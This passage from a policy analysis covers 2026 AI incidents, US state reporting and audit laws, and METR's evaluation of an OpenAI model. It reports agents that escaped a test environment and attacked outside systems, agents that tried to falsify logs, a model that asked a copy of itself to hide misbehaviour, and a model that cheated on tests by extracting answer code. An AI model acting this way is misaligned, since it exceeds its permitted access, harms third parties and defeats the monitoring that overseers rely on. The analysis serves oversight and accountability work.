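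The experiment is good evidence that flawed tasks can cause this behaviour, and therefore that removing them is worthwhile, but it does not show that Anthropic has removed enough of them. The company admits that flawed environments stayed in use because its human reviewers sometimes dismissed the software's warnings as false alarms. Drug laboratories make a similar mistake when they blame a failed result on an unproven laboratory error. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing warnings, but the post gives no figure for how often reviewers were wrong. In August the company was also planning an independent review by METR.

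Australia's government also reviewed the Medicare incident. On 10 November it accepted all the recommendations and promised a law requiring AI companies to report such breaches, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. It published the recommendations but not the findings, as noted in *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), an article from Bot Mutiny, a small site that tracks AI incidents. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the review examined OpenAI's corrective actions or only the government's own arrangements.

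### Weaker protection for research than for products

Parts of OpenAI's response resembled practice at a nuclear plant. The company had monitoring tools and staff on call. On 5 July responders preserved the damaged service's storage before rebuilding it, and the next day the company told the software's maker about the flaw. Its published timeline gives the times of many events to the minute. NIST's reactor staff, by comparison, had barely documented most of their earlier cases of unlatched fuel.

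OpenAI had taken more safety precautions with its products than with its research. Customers use its models with filters, standing instructions to stay within bounds and, in some products, a second model that reviews risky actions. The agents in ExploitGym had none of these. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that adding its standard product instructions and software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the task. OpenAI had also monitored models' reasoning mainly when staff used them to write code, and much less during training and testing. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a safety process built around release decisions was unlikely to catch the problem.

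Capability tests often require removing a model's safeguards, but a model without safeguards needs stronger containment and closer monitoring than a product does. In the summer of 2026, the companies often gave these models less containment and monitoring than they gave their products. The CDC made a comparable error when it moved anthrax samples to laboratories with less protection before confirming that the samples were sterile.

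OpenAI's September proposal to require safety cases would help with this, but it covers only training runs. If it had also covered tests, whoever restarted ExploitGym on 7 July would have had to explain why the agents could not get out again. A reviewer could then have asked about the messages the agents had been writing to one another since May.

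## Reporting laws and outside audits for AI developers

In the incidents of 2026, AI developers mostly decided for themselves when to tell outsiders that a test had gone wrong. Three US states have passed laws that partly limit that discretion, and one of them will also require outside audits.

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) has applied since January 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, following an amendment the governor signed in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes effect the same day, but many of its duties don't begin until 2028 (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026). The law firm DLA Piper (2026) thinks the state laws are becoming a national standard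 in practice.

All three cover "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year have the heaviest duties.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives an incident report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and the attorney general |
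| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if someone may soon die or be seriously hurt | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| First public summary of incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

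The deadlines also start at different moments. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. Illinois's 72 hours start when the developer knows enough for "a reasonable belief" that an incident has happened. New York counts from either that point or a formal determination, and doesn't specify which applies if they differ. A company that investigates for a month before concluding that an incident occurred could argue in California that it had not discovered anything until then. That argument would be harder to make in Illinois. A deadline doesn't help if nobody has noticed the incident, and OpenAI may have taken up to 54 days to notice the Medicare breach.

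These reports go to the state. None of the three laws requires a developer to tell the organisation whose computers its model entered, so the laws would not have given Services Australia an earlier warning. They also don't let officials halt a model because of an incident. Officials can pass the report to other agencies, and the attorney general can sue if the developer broke the law.

### Does a failed test count as an incident?

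The three laws share a definition of a "critical safety incident", and three of its four parts require actual harm. Two of these cover death or injury, one from theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and the other from loss of control of a model. The third covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the laws define as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

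The fourth part requires no harm. It applies when a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". The deception must happen "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", so SB 53 excludes deception that testers set out to provoke. New York and Illinois copied this exclusion.

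The table applies the definition to some possible cases.

| What happened | Is it a critical safety incident? |
|---|---|
| A model scores above the developer's threshold for dangerous capability | No |
| A model hides sabotage from its monitors in a test built to tempt it into doing so | No, because of the exclusion |
| A model deceives its monitors during ordinary work, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Yes |
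| An agent breaks into a government website without deceiving its developer, and nobody is hurt | No, unless the damage is enormous |
| A developer loses control of a model and someone is injured | Yes |

The attack on Hugging Face is a harder case. Some of the agents tried to falsify records of their actions, and nobody had designed the test to provoke deception, so the exclusion probably does not apply. OpenAI could still argue that the agents had not subverted anything, because the falsifications never reached the logs its monitors rely on. It could add that a break-in at one company does not show a higher risk of 50 deaths or a billion-dollar loss. A state official could reply that hundreds of agents escaping containment and attacking together does show a higher risk. The definition allows both arguments, and the developer makes the first decision because it holds the evidence.

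It is reasonable to exclude tests meant to provoke deception, because reporting their results would penalize companies for looking for the problem. Suppose one company builds 100 scenarios to tempt its model into deceiving people and another builds none. If every deception they provoked were a reportable incident, the first company would have more paperwork and look more dangerous. With the exclusion, however, officials who read only the incident reports would not learn how often models deceive their developers under controlled conditions, where the evidence is clearest.

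### Other ways a failed test can reach a regulator

Developers must disclose some failed tests in other documents. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, normally every three months. The developer must follow its own safety framework and may not make materially misleading statements about doing so. If the framework requires a failed test to be reported to the board and nobody reports it, the company has broken the law even if no incident occurred.

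These duties still leave gaps. Developers write the summaries themselves, and an average can hide a failure, as it did at Barr Laboratories. A transparency report is due only when a company releases a model, so OpenAI would not have needed to produce one when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. If OpenAI used the model internally, the quarterly summary might mention it, but only if OpenAI assessed the model's habit of exceeding its authority as a catastrophic risk. The laws would not cover GPT-4o's flattery.

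The European Union's AI Act also defines incidents mainly by their consequences. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report a "serious incident" to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The term covers death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, but it does not cover a poor test score on its own.

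The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, adds reporting deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. It allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, which could include one that injured nobody, so it is broader than the American definition in that respect. The code also requires signatories to give the AI Office a report on each model, including evaluation results, by the time the model goes on the market. A failed test would normally reach the regulator through that report.

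### Keeping records and protecting staff

The state laws do not themselves require developers to keep records of individual test runs. A developer that redacts part of a published document must keep the full version for five years. In Illinois, developers must also keep the full audit report for as long as the model is in use, plus five years. But a company that ran a test 1,000 times and published a summary stating that the model failed in 3 percent of runs could then delete all 1,000 transcripts, unless its own framework or another law required it to keep them. A retention rule is not enough by itself, since Three Mile Island's operators were required to keep their leak tests for five years and threw many of them away. Without such a rule, though, an auditor who finds the files missing can't cite a violation.

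Whistleblowers can fill some of these gaps. SB 53 prohibits a developer from silencing or punishing covered employees who disclose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company who can deal with the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share the reports every quarter with directors and officers, except any accused of wrongdoing. The ombudsman at Davis-Besse had no such schedule and apparently never processed the concern about acid on the vessel head.

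Illinois has nearly the same rules as California. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents the Illinois act's anonymous reporting channel as an improvement on California's SB 53, but SB 53 already requires one with the same monthly and quarterly updates. California may offer stronger protection. If an employee there shows that reporting a concern contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. The Illinois act has no such clause and creates no right to sue, so employees must rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that New York's act has no whistleblower provisions.

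Both laws define a covered employee as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That would include a safety tester, but perhaps not a network engineer who notices agents leaving messages for one another. Other employees must rely on general whistleblower laws, which both acts leave in place.

### What an Illinois auditor will be able to see

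From 1 January 2028, a large developer covered by SB 315 must hire an independent auditor every year. The developer pays, but the fee must not depend on the audit's outcome, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety.

The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including the full versions of documents the company published with redactions. But the company may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may restrict note-taking, copying or removing anything. Under those conditions, an auditor can check a signature on a release decision, but it would be very difficult to recalculate a test score from several thousand runs.

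The audit report must state whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material departures and assess the developer's internal controls. It must also describe the audit method, the information reviewed and any conflicts of interest. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also get the redacted copy, and the act gives them no explicit right to see the full report.

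The audit covers only the section of the act on safety frameworks and transparency, and the duty to report incidents is in another section. An auditor could examine how the framework deals with incidents, but the act does not require the auditor to determine whether the company reported them to the state. The auditor also checks whether the company followed a framework the company wrote itself, so a developer with a lax threshold could pass every year, much as Kewaunee's pumps could pass against a limit that was too low.

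### California regulates the auditors

California took a different approach in September 2026, passing two laws about AI auditors that don't require any developer to hire one. Under AB 1405, the state must set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The public can report misconduct, and the state can investigate auditors and remove them from the register.

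The second law, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reprints, lets the state designate auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks as "independent verification organizations". It defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls needed to comply with state law. By 2028 the state must publish criteria for choosing these organizations and procedures for suspending them for reasons such as conflicts of interest or poor documentation. Companies may pay them market rates, but again the fee may not depend on the result. The law gives auditors no right of access, so the company decides what to show them.

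The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who sponsored the law, describes it as a "voluntary flexible framework". An earlier draft would have created a state commission on AI safety and had the state develop minimum standards. Lawmakers removed both provisions in August 2026, and BSA, a software industry group, welcomed the change.

California will therefore have official lists of auditors, but AI developers won't have to use them. Illinois will require audits without keeping a list of qualified auditors. The two approaches could complement each other if Illinois regulators or developers treated a place on California's lists as evidence of competence.

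### Voluntary promises by the companies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to do the same. Embedded evaluators could see how staff handle a bad result as it arrives, whereas an annual auditor has to reconstruct the response from the files.

Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

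Without a law to enforce these promises, access and payment depend on each company's agreement with its evaluators. An evaluator who is refused a file cannot appeal to a regulator. A useful contract would let the evaluator see results before the release decision, contact the board directly, and publish a statement if the company withholds something or ends the arrangement.

### Three scores from one set of runs

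An evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows what an auditor would need to see. METR (2026) tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

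METR then had to decide what to do with the runs in which the model cheated. Suppose a task takes a person 20 hours and the model attempts it ten times. It solves the task legitimately twice, fails three times and cheats five times. The table shows the success rate in this invented example alongside METR's actual estimates.

| How testers treat cheating | Success rate in the example | METR's estimate of the time horizon |
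|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 2 of 10, or 20% | 11.3 hours |
| Discard the run | 2 of 5, or 40% | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | 7 of 10, or 70% | Over 270 hours |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs of the same model. METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure, but it also published the other two figures and considered none of the three a robust measurement.

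A model that copies the answer hasn't shown whether it could have found it, which is a reason to discard the run. But discarding runs is neutral only if the model cheats equally often on every kind of task. Here, it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks are designed to take a person 16 hours or more, so there were few long tasks to lose. The estimate then depends mostly on shorter tasks, with little evidence of where the model's success rate falls to half. METR's 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5 to 40 hours when it counted cheating as failure, and from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of work at 2,000 hours a year) when it discarded the runs.

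The choice of rule also affects which conclusion the result supports. A developer that wanted to show its model was too weak to be dangerous would prefer the rule that gives 11.3 hours, while one advertising the model to programmers would prefer the rule that gives 270. An auditor needs to know which rule the testers chose and when. If they wrote it down before seeing the scores, they could not have picked it for the answer it gave. The FDA has drug laboratories set their retesting rules in advance for the same reason.

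The auditor needs a record of every run as well as the rule. In the invented example, a file with only the five retained runs would show a 40 percent success rate and no sign that the model cheated in the other five. A complete list of runs from a computer log, including any that crashed or that someone stopped early, would show that five runs were missing from the file.

The auditor also has to check how testers identified cheating. If their software missed two of the five cheating runs and recorded them as honest successes, METR's standard rule would give a score of 4 out of 10 instead of 2. To catch such errors, the auditor would have to read some of the transcripts marked honest as well as those marked as cheating. METR also says that the prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so the file should include them too.

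### What outside reviewers have managed so far

For the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI gave METR access to the final model, to a version without its usual safeguards, and to the model's raw chain of thought. OpenAI also updated its answers to a questionnaire from METR's pilot Frontier Risk Report and shared information about internal incidents, including some in which a model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. This gave METR much more information than an outsider could get from a system card.

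In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement and agreed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post before publication. METR understood that the staff would check only for confidential information, and it says it changed none of its conclusions because of their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

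METR had no reliable time horizon for Sol, so it relied partly on other test scores from OpenAI and on the general trend in AI progress. It concluded that Sol had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. That judgement seems reasonable, but part of the evidence came from OpenAI, whose model METR was judging.

METR also found some of Sol's bad behaviour reassuring. The model cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and OpenAI detected and reported it, which suggested to METR that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. METR might worry more if a future model misbehaved less, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks outsiders cannot determine whether this has happened through ordinary pre-release tests, since they would need deep access to the company's internal systems. The need for such access is probably the best argument for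 embedding evaluators.

The summer's events showed a weakness in METR's reassurance. In its 26 June post, METR praised OpenAI's extensive monitoring of the models its staff used. The next day, OpenAI's responders traced an alarm to the ExploitGym agents, which were running in a test, where OpenAI's monitoring was much weaker. A reviewer who judges a company by the incidents it detects can easily miss a part of the company that has little monitoring.

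METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published reports on the Hugging Face attack in August. METR had enough access to the transcripts to establish much of what the agents had done. A full audit would also have covered the company's conduct, including why work continued after the warnings in May and June.

Outside review of companies' risk assessments is also at an early stage. METR's risk report is a pilot, and Anthropic's trust has been able to request external reviews only since April 2026. Regular reviews would let an outsider compare a company's answers from year to year, as NRC inspectors do at nuclear plants.

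### Objections to outside audits

Outside audits could leak sensitive material, since a developer's files may include unpatched software flaws, instructions for dangerous experiments and test questions that lose their value if they become public. METR thinks it is very reasonable for companies to check an outsider's report for sensitive technical details. Illinois lets companies keep the material on their premises, which is sensible, but a ban on notes would undermine the audit. A company could instead give the auditor a secure computer on site, with every test run and the software to analyse them, and store the auditor's working papers there. The auditor could then recalculate the scores without taking anything away.

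The cost to companies is harder to assess because Illinois has not yet required any audits. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025) records the industry's concern that auditing is expensive and immature, and the California Legislature's *AB 1405* estimates that running a register would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year. If an audit cost $5 million, that would be 1 percent of revenue for the smallest company Illinois covers and a much smaller share for the leading developers. OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to search its old records for incidents, or more than $5 million every ten days. The size of the fine may be a bigger problem than the cost of an audit, because a company that skips its first audit faces a penalty of at most $1 million, which could be less than the audit costs.

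Critics also say there are no settled standards to audit against. According to Citizen Portal, a California Chamber of Commerce witness called AB 1405 "premature" and warned that a register without clear standards would lead to inconsistent audits and distrust. A supporter at the same hearing compared AI audits to audited financial statements. But unlike accountants, who share rules for what counts as revenue, AI developers have no shared rules for what counts as a dangerous score. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which do not define a dangerous score either.

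This objection is strong against an audit that claims to certify a model as safe, but much weaker against one that checks records. An auditor can already find out whether a company ran the tests it promised, kept a record of every run, set its rules in advance and got the right person to approve the release. California's law also requires working groups of AI engineers and safety experts to help identify standards, and these groups would have more information to use if some companies had already been audited.

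BSA argues that impact assessments and risk management programmes can serve the same purpose as outside audits without the problems that audits cause. Companies need both, but neither can show an outsider that the company is assessing itself honestly. Managers can also misjudge their own programmes, as they did at Davis-Besse.

The most serious difficulty is that auditors depend on their clients. Illinois prohibits fees tied to the result, but a developer still chooses its auditor and can choose another the following year. Because there are only a handful of companies to audit, losing one client could cost an auditor much of its income, so it has a reason to be lenient even if the fee is fixed.

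California has also softened its rules on auditors working for the companies they audit. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. According to CalMatters, the final version bars them from seeking or accepting a job with a client during the audit, and from having interests that could impair their independence. An auditor could therefore write a favourable report and apply for a job at the company once the audit ends.

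States could make auditors less dependent on the developers they audit by choosing the auditors themselves. Illinois and New York already charge large developers a share of the cost of administering their laws. They could collect audit fees the same way and assign each company an auditor for several years. The developer would still pay, but it could not replace an auditor who reported a failure.
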